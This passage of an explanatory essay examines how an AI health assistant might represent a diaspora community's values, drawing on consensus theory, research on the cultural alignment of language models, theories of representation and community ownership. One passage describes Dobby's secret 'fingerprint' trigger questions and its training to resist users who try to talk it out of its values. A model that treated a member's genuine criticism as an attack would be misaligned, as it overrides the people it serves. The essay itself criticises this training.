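share of variance explained by membership = d² / (d² + 4) = 0.25 / 4.25 ≈ 0.06.

The two distributions overlap by about 80 per cent. Membership explains about 6 per cent of the variance, and the rest is variation within each group. If the developer draws one member and one other resident at random, the member has the higher score 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if membership made no difference.

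The same gap matters more when the association plans a service. About 2.3 per cent of the other residents score more than two standard deviations above their own average, while 6.7 per cent of members score above that same threshold. People with very strong views on family decisions are therefore nearly three times as common among members. This gives the association good reason to prepare material for them, but they are still a small minority, so it has little reason to assume that a particular member wants it.

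Critics often add that people vary more within ethnic groups than between them, a claim Zanting and colleagues quote from one of their 52 articles. In the two-group case above, this is true of any trait unless the group averages are at least two standard deviations apart. A difference between groups can therefore be large enough to matter for a service even when most of the variation is within each group.

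Trait lists are less accurate still, because they combine traits. Suppose 70 per cent of members hold each of five norms, and holding one norm makes a member no more likely to hold another. About 17 per cent (0.7⁵) would then hold all five, or roughly 3,400 of the association's 20,000 members. An assistant that assumed all five norms would be wrong on at least one point about the other 16,600. The list would still have some basis, since only about 50 members would hold none of the five. With ten such norms, fewer than 3 per cent would fit the whole list. Norms in real communities often go together, which raises the share who fit, but it can never exceed 70 per cent.

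### Testing whether a group shares its answers

Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, tests whether a group has one common outlook or several different ones, which percentages on single questions do not show. Romney, Weller and Batchelder designed it in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for an ethnographer who knows neither the right answers to questions about a culture nor which informants know them. They assumed that people who know the answers agree with one another more than people who are guessing.

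The model assumes that one set of correct answers, the answer key, applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that any given person is equally likely to know the answer to each question. Romney and colleagues call this likelihood the person's "competence", written D. Here the word means knowledge of one's own group's answers, not a clinician's training. Someone who does not know an answer picks at random from the L options.

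Two people, i and j, give the same answer if both know it, or if luck brings them together. The probability of a match is

P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L.

If M is the share of questions on which the two actually matched, removing the effect of guessing gives their corrected agreement:

M* = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1) = DᵢDⱼ.

If two members with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 answer yes-or-no questions, the product of their competences is 0.4, so they should give the same answer to 0.4 + 0.6/2, or 70 per cent, of the questions. An analyst who sees only the 70 per cent can recover the product as 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The analyst can't tell from one pair which member knows more, but three people form three pairs, which gives enough equations to estimate all three competences. The analyst then infers the answer key by giving more weight to the people with higher competence.

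Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. They estimated each student's competence without using the answer key, and these estimates correlated at 0.93 with those based on the key. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on one question because most of the students wrongly believed that Burton was the star of the film *Spartacus*. Consensus analysis finds what a group believes, so the association cannot use it to check a drug dose.

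To test whether there is one answer key, the analyst makes a table of corrected agreement between every pair of people and breaks it down into patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If everybody draws on the same key, one pattern should account for nearly all of the agreement. The usual rule is that the largest eigenvalue should be at least three times the second largest, and that everyone's estimated competence should be positive. The students' two largest eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of just over five.

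The threshold of three is a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports the ratio for eight datasets. The ratio was below three for four of them, and the consensus model performed well on those too. Researchers have still used the rule for questions close to the association's. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applies it to the answers of 392 people, and *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* applies it to a whole sample and then to its urban and rural parts. The association could do the same with its three generations.

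It should do so even if the whole membership passes. Suppose older and younger members form two equal camps, each with its own answer key, and everyone is equally competent. If the two keys agree on a share K of yes-or-no questions, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues is K / (1 − K). The ratio is exactly three if the camps agree on 75 per cent of the questions. At 80 per cent it is four, so the membership passes even though the camps disagree on one question in five, possibly including whether to tell a patient about her cancer.

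Romney and colleagues' full criterion gives some protection, since they also expect the remaining eigenvalues to be small and to decrease slowly. A second eigenvalue much larger than the third suggests a second camp. Some versions of the theory allow for several answer keys, and *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on one of them.

A related risk is that a small sample drawn from one branch of an association will miss disagreements with other branches. Romney and colleagues expected six to ten informants to be enough where agreement is high, which will appeal to an association with little money.

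The theory also fits knowledge better than values. Romney and colleagues meant it for shared beliefs and excluded personal preferences. If the association applies it to values, a member who wants to hear her own diagnosis in full will get a low competence score because most others disagree with her, and the method will give her answer less weight. The association can use the test to find out whether a shared answer exists, but it should not use the scores to decide whose opinion counts.

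### Consensus among language models

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used cultural consensus theory to compare language models with people. The human answers came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and covered ten countries and twelve topics. They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer the same questions, wording the request six ways, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country.

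They departed from the original method by measuring agreement with correlation, without the correction for guessing, and by replacing the three-to-one rule with a comparison between models and people. For each group, they calculated the share of all agreement that the first pattern explained, then subtracted the people's figure from the models'. A positive result means that the models agreed with one another more than the country's people did. They also counted how often the models' consensus answer matched the human one.

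| Topic | Matching answers, ethnically mixed countries | Matching answers, less mixed countries | Models' share minus people's, mixed | Models' share minus people's, less mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 100% | 80% | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Corruption | 80% | 88% | +0.23 | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 36% | 48% | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.31 |

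On religion and corruption, the models mostly matched the human consensus but exaggerated how widely people share it. On science and technology, they agreed closely on answers that mostly differed from the human consensus, so a developer could not have taken their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The models were more uniform than people on ten of the twelve topics in the mixed countries and on eight in the others.

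The set-up explains part of this uniformity. Pothugunta and Lalor asked for the answer of "someone from" a country and turned off the randomness in the models' output. Sixty guesses at a typical citizen will vary less than the citizens do. But a developer who asks models to stand in for a community would run into the same problem.

The sample questions on happiness and well-being are about how often a family has gone without food, medicine or income, so the models' poor results on that topic are partly a failure to guess living conditions. Pothugunta and Lalor labelled countries "single-culture" or "multi-culture" by the chance that two random inhabitants belong to different ethnic groups. This equates culture with ethnicity, which Kleinman and Benson object to. The models included GPT-4o and two from the Llama 3 family, all now outdated, so the method will remain useful longer than the figures.

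An artificial group can easily pass the consensus test. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes an alignment method in which one model plays four characters from each of 20 countries. When the characters answered 310 scenarios, every country passed, with typical ratios of 22 or 23. The paper treats this as evidence that the four characters share a coherent view, though it notes that they still disagreed in about one scenario in ten. But the same model produced all four sets of answers, which violates the assumption that people answer independently. The result shows that the model is consistent, but the country's inhabitants may still be divided.

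### Where alignment projects draw the line

Before anyone can test for consensus, somebody has to choose whom to include. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, surveyed 57 papers on language technology and culture from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36 per cent used nationality to distinguish cultures. In 28 per cent of the papers, the stated limitations include a failure to capture variation within groups.

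The main alternatives to nationality are demographic labels, online forums and membership that people choose for themselves.

| Boundary | Why developers use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Large surveys already exist | Regions, minorities and migrants, who may fit neither the old country nor the new one |
| Demographic label | Labels are easy to collect and combine | How much the label matters to the person, and people who fit no single category |
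| Online forum | Discussions and votes are plentiful | People who do not post or vote, and most of their lives outside the forum's subject |
| Self-chosen membership | People have decided for themselves to belong | People who never joined, and those who left because they disagreed |

Even after a developer has chosen a country, how well a model appears to match it depends on how the question is asked. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. On a scale where higher means closer to the real survey results, its score for China was 0.60 when it gave only an answer and 0.68 when it reasoned first, though the margins of error overlap. When it expressed its opinion in an editorial, a social media post or another realistic setting, between 29 and 40 per cent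 of its texts took no clear side. A community member's message to a health assistant is more like these settings than like a survey, so a model that scores well on the survey may not match the community as well in use.

Demographic labels can divide people more finely than countries do, but some people do not fit them. Braun and colleagues describe Grace, a medical student who had to record a Cape Verdean patient's race under the protocol for high blood pressure. The patient had come to the United States when young, and many Cape Verdeans have both European and African ancestors. Grace could not tell whether to call him Black, white, African American or an immigrant. Rates of high blood pressure would not have helped her much, since the rate among African Americans is 3.5 times that of Nigerians living in Africa but only three quarters that of Germans in Germany.

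A label also does not show how much it matters to the person it describes. Shepherd points out that some people follow only parts of a culture, some belong to several, and some belong to one in name only. To find out, Kleinman and Benson have the clinician begin by asking patients about their ethnic identity and whether it matters to them.

Developers sometimes decide what a community label stands for by collecting statements from the internet of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted". Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only learn stereotypes. For example, people in the American Midwest say "pop" for a fizzy drink, and others remark on it. A program that uses such remarks learns what people say about Midwesterners. It misses habits that nobody thinks to mention, and it may pick up remarks about habits that have since faded. For a small diaspora, outsiders may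 have written much of the available text.

CommunityBench, Lin and Wei's benchmark, avoids some of this by using what people write and vote for in their own forums. Lin and Wei kept Reddit posts with at least ten comments. A language model wrote a profile of each forum's values from its 50 most upvoted posts, and a description of each discussion's style and range of opinion from its top 20 comments. Other comments became the options in 12,149 test questions across the 6,919 forums. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so ten votes for and five against look the same as 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei had to estimate the real counts to work out how opinion was divided.

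The community therefore includes whoever happened to vote, and its profile comes from whatever was most popular, which can exclude minority views before the test begins. The test also averages fewer than two questions per forum, which is enough to compare models across thousands of communities but too few to show whether a model understands any one of them.

Besides choosing the preferred answer, the models had to estimate how opinion was divided, write a reply in the community's style, and identify a community from a question, its answers and the split of opinion. GPT-4o identified the right community 84 per cent of the time but chose the preferred answer only 39 per cent of the time, so a model can evidently identify a community without reliably choosing the answer its members prefer. When Lin and Wei removed the split of opinion, GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy at identification,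 so it was probably recognising the subject and vocabulary.

DeepSeek-R1's estimates came closest to the overall division of opinion, but it named the most popular option in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. An assistant with similar results would do well on a test of diversity but still misreport what most members think.

Community data did have an advantage over labels. Lin and Wei trained a small model on their forum data, and it predicted individuals' answers in a separate social survey better than a model that received only the individuals' demographic details. Predictions were most accurate when the description combined several group identities, and the most useful identity depended on the subject. Religion helped with questions about citizenship, for example, and social status with questions about the role of government. This supports the idea that people belong to several communities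 at once and counts against choosing one boundary for every purpose.

The diaspora association's membership list already provides a boundary. Everyone on it chose to join, so the developer does not have to guess anyone's ethnicity from a surname. But people may have joined for the language classes or the festivals, so their membership is weak evidence of how they would want to hear bad news. Members who disagreed strongly with the association may also have left, so a consensus test of those who remain could overstate how united the wider diaspora is.

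Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from the application instead. In their example of a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality, and they give a developer something practical to change. The association could draw several boundaries. The language someone reads would determine which version of a leaflet they receive, and where they live in the city would determine which clinics the assistant recommends. Membership would matter only for questions where the association wants the assistant to reflect its members' values, such as the daughter's question about her mother's diagnosis. The developer already knows that members disagree on that question, and no boundary will produce a single answer unless it excludes some of them.

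## Choosing who speaks for the community

Members of the diaspora association disagree about how to break bad news, so the developer cannot learn "the community's view" by asking whoever is available. But somebody has to judge the assistant's answers, write its principles and approve the finished product. The developer could turn to the association's elected president, a few hundred members chosen at random by a survey firm, an anthropologist who has studied the diaspora for twenty years, or the nurse who objected to the assistant's advice, who grew up in the community and has cared for its dying patients. There is a different reason to consult each of them, and a developer who confuses these reasons will overstate what a consultation achieved.

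### Four claims to represent a group

| Claim | Who could make it | What it supports | What it does not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical resemblance | Members whom the survey firm picks at random | An estimate of how opinion divides | Power to decide for the others |
| Expertise | The anthropologist | History and patterns that members may not notice | Members' present wishes, or their permission |
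| Lived experience | The nurse | Knowledge of how such advice feels and where it goes wrong | Evidence of how common her experience is |
| Authorisation | The president | Power to commit the association, within the job members gave | Knowledge of what members think about illness |

Resemblance is the easiest claim to check, and small panels often fail the check. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the membership, the chance that a random panel of n people includes nobody from it is

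(1 − p)ⁿ.

A panel of 12 has a 28 per cent chance of missing a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the members, and a 54 per cent chance of missing one that makes up a twentieth. With 44 people, the chances fall to about 1 and 10 per cent. These figures assume that everyone the firm picks agrees to take part, which is unlikely. Even a perfect sample has no authority to decide for the other members, since nobody asked them whether it could.

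Authorisation may also cover only some matters. Members may have elected the president to run language classes and festivals, which gives the president little standing to decide what an assistant tells a cancer patient's daughter. In *Democracy within, justice without*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin (2021) treats authorisation as a matter of degree, and calls it more formal when its procedure is more codified, reliable and repeatable. It can also be informal. When Martin Luther King negotiated with the city and the bus company during the Montgomery bus boycott, whether he could commit the boycotters depended on whether they had accepted him in that role. Accountability is separate, because a group may be able to choose a representative but not remove one, or the reverse.

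### The risks of speaking and of silence

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for a group without its authorisation, particularly when the speaker is unlike its members or more privileged than they are. She worries that listeners judge words partly by who says them, so a privileged speaker can reinforce the low standing of the people the speaker means to help. Some feminists concluded that they should speak only for themselves. Alcoff rejects this as a general rule, since keeping silent also has consequences and can be a way of avoiding responsibility. She suggests that would-be speakers ask why they want to speak, how their own position affects what they say, whether they will answer for it, and what effect their words are likely to have. A developer's good intentions do not guarantee a good effect, so the developer would have to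 find out how community members fare once the assistant is in use.

*Speaking for Others* (Salkin, 2024) studies people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although no formal procedure selected them. In one example, a resident complains at a council meeting, perhaps only on her own behalf. If the councillors hear the complaint as the whole neighbourhood's, they make her its representative. In 1895 Rufus Bullock, a former governor of Georgia, introduced Booker T. Washington to a mixed audience as a representative of Black Americans. Washington then promised white southerners that Black Americans would be patient, and he called agitation for social equality folly. Black Americans had not elected him, but presidents later sought his advice on race, and even his critic W. E. B. Du Bois acknowledged that he had become the group's one recognised spokesman.

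Since the audience confers the role, people can acquire it against their will or without knowing. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, calls them unwilling and unwitting representatives. Townsend and Lupin describe people whom others keep treating as spokespersons for a group even though both the people themselves and the group reject that role for them.

In an alignment project, the developer is the audience. Suppose the nurse says in a test session that families should decide together, and the developer writes down that "the community prefers family decisions". The developer has made her a representative of the community, and she may never find out. The developer can easily avoid this by recording the remark as one member's opinion and telling her how the project will use it.

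Without imperfect spokespeople, a community often has nobody to speak for it, as Salkin's examples show. Few elected politicians will question harsh residency rules for registered sex offenders, because voters would punish them for it, so campaigners and film-makers do it instead. Rigoberta Menchú, who speaks Spanish and K'iche', could bring Indigenous Guatemalans' concerns to a government that had overlooked them. Informal representatives can also tell people that they belong to a group with shared interests, as labour organisers do. If nobody speaks for a small diaspora, its members still get an AI assistant, but it reflects the judgements of the people who trained the underlying model.

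Salkin also lists the dangers. A representative may be wrong about the group. In 2015 Benjamin Netanyahu called himself an emissary of the entire Jewish people while opposing the nuclear deal with Iran, and a critic replied that 52 per cent of American Jews supported the diplomacy. A representative may favour the better-off members. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference campaigned for the vote and for equal treatment in public places, but some of the Black sharecroppers it claimed to represent could barely afford a bus fare. An outsider can displace better-suited members, as critics say the singer Bono did by speaking for Africans on HIV. A representative's concessions are hard to take back. Du Bois complained that white Americans were only too willing to accept Washington's modest demands as all that Black people wanted.

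That last danger is acute with a model, because if a developer trains an assistant on the first description of the community that somebody supplies, the assistant repeats that description to members and outsiders alike. Anyone who disagrees then has to argue against an answer people have already heard many times.

Salkin sets out duties for informal representatives instead of concluding that they should stop. They should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism, and use their position to fight the injustices the group faces. When these duties conflict, those to the group's members come first unless there is a special justification. Salkin also points out that a group can have any number of informal representatives, who may contradict one another. The association could therefore put forward several members who disagree, which would give the developer a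 truer picture than any one of them could.

### Brokers, boards and co-production in healthcare

Health services have long relied on cultural brokers, often community members who work for a clinic, to explain patients and staff to each other. A broker's language and lived experience are enough to explain what one patient meant, but not to answer a doctor who asks what "your people" think of hospices, because that means speaking for the whole community. Elders may have authority by custom, though younger members may not accept it on every subject. Advisory boards bring community members into the institution, as Cross and colleagues wanted in 1989, but the institution usually picks the members and can ignore their advice.

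Co-production goes further, because community members share the work and the decisions. It is rare in published training. In a University of Leicester review, *Cultural competency and inclusion training for healthcare professionals*, Beeston, Chitrakar and colleagues (2026) found 21 evaluated programmes for practising staff, only one of which was fully co-produced. Its LGBTQ+ community members were equal partners in designing, delivering and evaluating the training, which included five storytelling events. Other programmes used community facilitators or panels of experts, a more limited form of consultation. The review left out student courses and unpublished training, so co-production may be more common than one in 21. Trainees liked hearing from people with lived experience, but Beeston and colleagues call the evidence limited, and trainees' approval does not show that patients received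 better care.

In the European Psychiatric Association's guidance, Schouler-Ocak and colleagues now advise services to employ peers, design care jointly with users and recruit staff from more countries. They also ask clinicians to treat patients as experts on their own experience. But a patient's expertise about her own illness gives her no special knowledge of how other patients from the same country want to be treated, and recruiting a doctor from that country does not make the doctor its representative.

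Bioethicists have disagreed about whether a group can consent to anything. The question became pressing in the 1990s, when geneticists studied named populations and their findings could stigmatise people who had never given a sample. Eric Juengst argued in 1998 against asking groups for permission, because the populations geneticists sample rarely coincide with groups that have leaders. If the elders of one village agree to a study, they expose everyone of the same descent elsewhere to its findings, and if they refuse, the researchers can go to the next village. Asking for permission also encourages the idea that a social group is a biological unit.

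Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2000 that communities need protection, and that the kind of protection should depend on how they are organised. If a community has a legitimate political authority, as many Indigenous nations do, researchers should seek that authority's consent as well as each participant's. If it has only representative organisations, researchers should consult them. A scattered population with neither cannot consent as a group, and researchers should not claim that it has.

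Weijer and Emanuel's rule suits the association better than a simple yes or no. Its board, or a vote of its members, can agree to a project in the association's name, but this doesn't settle how to protect members who dissent. Juengst's objection still applies to the wider diaspora. If the developer advertises the assistant as the voice of everyone from the region, the assistant will shape how outsiders see people who never joined the association, and the board has no authority to accept that risk for them.

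### Who decided in alignment projects

Alignment researchers have begun to consult the public. Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to help write the principles for a model. STELA, from Google DeepMind, used discussion groups to find out what rules people from under-represented communities wanted. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reviews both projects and proposes that communities own their alignment outright. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) describes Dobby, a model from the company Sentient, for which a community is defined by ownership.

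| Project | Who took part | Who set the questions | How it treats disagreement | Who can refuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | The organisers, though participants could add statements | Votes produce one set of principles | Anthropic |
| STELA | 44 people in focus groups | The researchers | Groups debate, then researchers merge the rules into one set | The developer |
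| Community-owned alignment (a proposal) | Any community that wants a model of itself | The community | Subgroups can leave and make their own version | The community, by withdrawing its licence |
| Dobby | Contributors to a small data campaign | Sentient chose the themes and mixed the data | Future versions will weight values by members' financial stake | Owners, by penalising companies that break the terms |

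Collective Constitutional AI had a larger sample than STELA, but STELA gave participants more opportunity for discussion. Peter and Devlin note that STELA's participants were apparently well paid and had time to argue, while Collective Constitutional AI published little about its participants beyond where they lived. Both projects looked for principles that would apply everywhere. STELA, for example, produced the sensible rule that a model should not pretend to know the user personally. That rule does not help a model answer a daughter who asks whether to tell her mother about a cancer diagnosis.

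A consultation that looks for agreement is likely to leave this gap. The association's members are split three ways on the daughter's question. A vote for broadly acceptable principles might settle only the questions members need least help with, producing "be kind" and "respect the family", which nearly everyone supports, but no principle on the disputed point. The assistant would then handle that point however the underlying model already does.

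Participants could not compel either developer to use their work. Peter and Devlin report that Anthropic used only one of the publicly chosen principles in its next models, although it acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. They place these projects, and three others that gathered data from a wider range of people, at the consultative end of participation because people supplied material and the developer decided what to do with it. They also cite critics who think such exercises give companies political legitimacy without giving anyone else power.

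Hiring a diverse group of raters is an even weaker approach. Peter and Devlin draw on research into data workers, who often face heavy workloads and may go unpaid for extra hours if a client rejects their work. Many therefore give the answers they think the client wants. Even if the raters matched the association's membership exactly, the developer could mostly learn what the raters guessed it would accept.

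A model that behaves well does not solve this problem. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) distinguishes alignment (whether a system pursues the right goals safely) from legitimacy (whether the people under it accept somebody's right to set those goals). Social media companies gave billions of people a way to publish and still faced anger over who made the rules. Meta responded with an Oversight Board that reviews decisions and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks such a body can make moderation less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to make the rules. He wants rules to come from institutions that people already recognise, with reasons they can follow and a real chance of appeal. However, members may accept an assistant they never voted on, or reject one that their elected board approved, so the association should check both whether members accept the assistant and whether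 it was properly authorised.

### Community ownership

Peter and Devlin's proposal would give communities the power to decide how they are portrayed. Their example is a computer game in which a language model generates the characters' dialogue. A studio would normally decide how to portray, say, an Indigenous people. Under the proposal, the people would train the model to portray them and license their version to studios, and could withdraw the licence if they disliked a storyline. A technique called low-rank adaptation makes this affordable, because the community trains and stores only a small file of changes that turn a shared model into its own version. It can give a studio this file without sharing its raw data.

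Members who dislike their community's model can make another. Peter and Devlin imagine bankers who disagree with the bankers' model and set up "bankers for Bitcoin". No central committee has to reconcile the two, since a game can include both.

Peter and Devlin have not built this system, and they say it would need rigorous testing, partly because the changes may not remove biases in the shared model. They cite a precedent for the licensing in which Māori speakers developed data on their own language and licensed it, which let them decide who could use it and on what terms. The precedent shows that a community can keep control of its data, but not how it should decide what a model says on a question that divides its members.

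A dissenting subgroup also needs money, skill and enough data to split off and train its own version, so the members with most reason to leave may be least able to. And some decisions have to be made jointly. The association could offer three versions of its advice on breaking bad news, but a family that disagrees about telling the mother her diagnosis still has to choose one course of action.

Peter and Devlin reject full community ownership for some uses, such as a chatbot that informs voters. If each political party had its own chatbot, supporters would hear only their own side. Peter and Devlin therefore want parties, citizens and independent monitors to agree on one system, with a central authority to settle any remaining disagreements. A health assistant needs both arrangements. Community members can reasonably own the advice on how to break bad news, while drug doses should come from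 the same medical authorities for everyone.

Oh and colleagues call an AI loyal if a community owns it, shares its values and controls what it does. Ownership therefore defines the community for Dobby, their adaptation of two of Meta's Llama models to favour personal freedom, libertarian ideas and cryptocurrency. To protect the owners, they add "fingerprints", which are secret questions that the model answers in a distinctive way. A company that wants to run the model signs an agreement and deposits money. Checkers pose as ordinary users and ask the secret questions. If the company's service gives the distinctive answer but has no record of permission for that query, the company has used the model outside the agreement and loses money. The owners can use the same method to identify a company that has retrained the model to express other values.

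This creates a penalty for ignoring owners, which Collective Constitutional AI and STELA did not do for their participants. But people choose to become owners, probably because they already like cryptocurrency, so their agreement about it is weak evidence of anything beyond who joined. Oh and colleagues also plan to weight members' values by their financial stake, so if 20 of 1,000 owners held 60 per cent of the stake, they could outvote the other 980. The data for Dobby came from a small campaign that did not use the automated system they propose. The training data included material from Sentient's own white paper, so the model learned the company's views along with the community's.

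Oh and colleagues also train the model to keep to the community's values when users try to talk it out of them. In their example, a hostile user tells it to pretend that it has lost its life savings to cryptocurrency and to explain why Bitcoin is a scam. But a real owner who had lost her savings might write something very similar, and a model that treats criticism as an attack will resist her too. The association should avoid training that makes its assistant defend the majority's position against the association's own members.

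### Models in place of people

Consulting people is slow, so some developers ask a model to answer as if it were a member of the group. The model has none of the four claims to speak for it. It has no experience of belonging, the members haven't authorized it to represent them, and a developer would still need to test whether it resembles them. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson reported in 2025 that models in this role tend to give less varied answers than real members do. The models' answers can also sound more like outsiders imitating the group than members describing themselves. If a developer uses such answers to check an assistant for stereotypes, the answers may themselves be stereotyped.

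A model might do better if it represented one person who had told it what she thinks. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes. It then joins debates on its own, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed group statements. A voting rule picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its actions that may have misrepresented them.

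Agents' opinions in a debate were more alike when the agents relied on their notes than when they had first interviewed users on the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means practically identical in meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as uniform, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' own views were influencing the opinions. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may differ from others, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

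The right to make corrections did little to help, since only eight of the 91 users whose agents the website hosted had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues cannot tell satisfied users from inattentive ones, and neither could the association if it gave its members such agents. The website also fills in votes by placing each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent next looks. A user can therefore temporarily have a recorded position on a statement that neither she nor her agent has read.

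Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing a group statement. The website's own method produced the statements that best matched users' recorded views, but they were vague, scoring about 2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. The most specific method scored between 3 and 4, but the two judges' ratings differed on how well its statements matched users' views. Both judges were language models that read the agents' notes and opinions, so the comparison measures the models' estimates of what users would accept, which no user confirmed.

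The association could still use an agent to prepare for a consultation, for example to find confusing questions before members see them. It should not count an agent's answer as a member's unless that member has read and approved it.

### How institutions absorb objections

An institution can record what real people say without changing anything in response. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about public technology in three American places. They argue that agencies decide in advance what kinds of comment their forms and reports will include, and that this excludes the objections that would constrain the agencies most, especially demands not to use a system.

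Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score families when someone reports possible child abuse or neglect. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. Its evaluation listed the outside participants as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents includes families whom the tool might score among the participants. Other researchers had heard affected families object to treating poverty as a sign of risk, but Pandey and Saxena found no discussion of this objection as a design issue in any official document.

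Detroit did hear from the people affected. At a council meeting in September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty said the city was using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilman answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Petty had questioned whether the system should exist, but the councilman treated her objection as one preference to weigh against another. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquired new surveillance technology, but it exempted emergencies, as defined by the police.

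Oakland in California gave residents more power. Its council may approve surveillance equipment only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that set Oakland apart:

- The law allowed for refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
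- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
- Review continued every year.

These conditions did not guarantee compliance. A lawsuit later accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents from the commission. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff.

Pandey and Saxena studied documents and did not interview officials, so they cannot rule out that someone took the missing objections seriously in private. They also chose the three places because they differed. Oakland had unusually strong campaigners, and one successful case cannot show which of the four conditions mattered most. But their account explains how the developer could hold many meetings with the association without learning of any inconvenient objections. If the feedback form only lets members rate the assistant's tone, accuracy and ease of use, a member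 who thinks software should not advise on a dying parent has nowhere to say so.

Unlike Detroit's residents, the association is the customer, so it can write Oakland's conditions into the contract before work starts. The contract could require the developer to show that the assistant works, reviewers whom the developer does not pay to examine it, and members to vote on its release and again each year. Withholding the final payment until after the first vote would give members a remedy that does not depend on goodwill.

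### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who hears that an assistant "represents the community" should ask for evidence on each of these points:

1. Does the claim rest on resemblance, expertise, lived experience or authorisation? A survey report cannot prove authorisation, and the minutes of an election cannot prove that members agree about illness.
2. Who chose the speakers, for what task, and how can members replace them?
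3. Do the speakers know that the developer treats them as representatives, and have they agreed to it?
4. Which members did the consultation miss? The auditor can compare participants with the membership list by age, language and branch, and should ask separately about people who never joined.
5. Who wrote the questions, and could a participant add one or say that the assistant should not answer a certain kind of question at all?
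6. What happened to minority answers between the raw responses and the final text?
7. What did the consultation change? Drafts from before and after it are better evidence than a count of meetings.
8. Who could have stopped the release, who can withdraw the assistant now, and did those rules exist before the consultation?
9. Did a model answer for anybody, and did that person check the answer?

The developer should then claim no more than the answers support. If the board approved the advice on bad news after a survey in which half the members preferred something else, the assistant can tell the daughter so, but it should not present the advice as what her community believes.

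## Setting what a community may decide for its members

Suppose the diaspora association passes the audit. Members elected the board partly to oversee the assistant, and after a fair consultation the board decided that families should handle bad news together. The board can now state the association's position with full authority, but it still cannot decide that the daughter's 84-year-old mother will not hear about her own cancer. Some decisions belong to one member even if all the others disagree with her. Political philosophers argued over which decisions these are in the 1990s debate about special rights for cultural minorities.

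### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends such rights on liberal grounds in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that people's self-respect depends on the respect others show their culture, and that giving up one's culture is very hard. Because minority members have less secure access to their own culture than the majority has to its culture, he argues that fairness entitles them to special protections.

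Kymlicka distinguishes these *external protections*, which limit what the wider society can do to a group, from *internal restrictions*, which limit what the group's own members can do. Stopping outsiders from buying a group's land is an external protection, while penalising members who change religion is an internal restriction. Kymlicka supports external protections that make groups more equal, but rejects internal restrictions that stop members from questioning or revising their traditions.

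The association imposes an external protection if it forbids the developer to resell the assistant as the voice of the diaspora, and an internal restriction if it has the assistant hide information about contraception from unmarried members. Some rules are both. When a people holds its land in common, outsiders cannot buy it, but members also cannot offer a plot as security for a loan.

Outsiders may judge a restriction unjust without having the authority to overrule it. In 1939 the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico, adopted a rule that gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez challenged the rule, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court held that federal law did not let her sue the Pueblo over it. Kymlicka thinks liberals may criticise such rules but should be slow to impose their own on a self-governing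 people. A software developer has an easier choice, because refusing to build a restriction leaves the association free to govern itself and to hire someone else.

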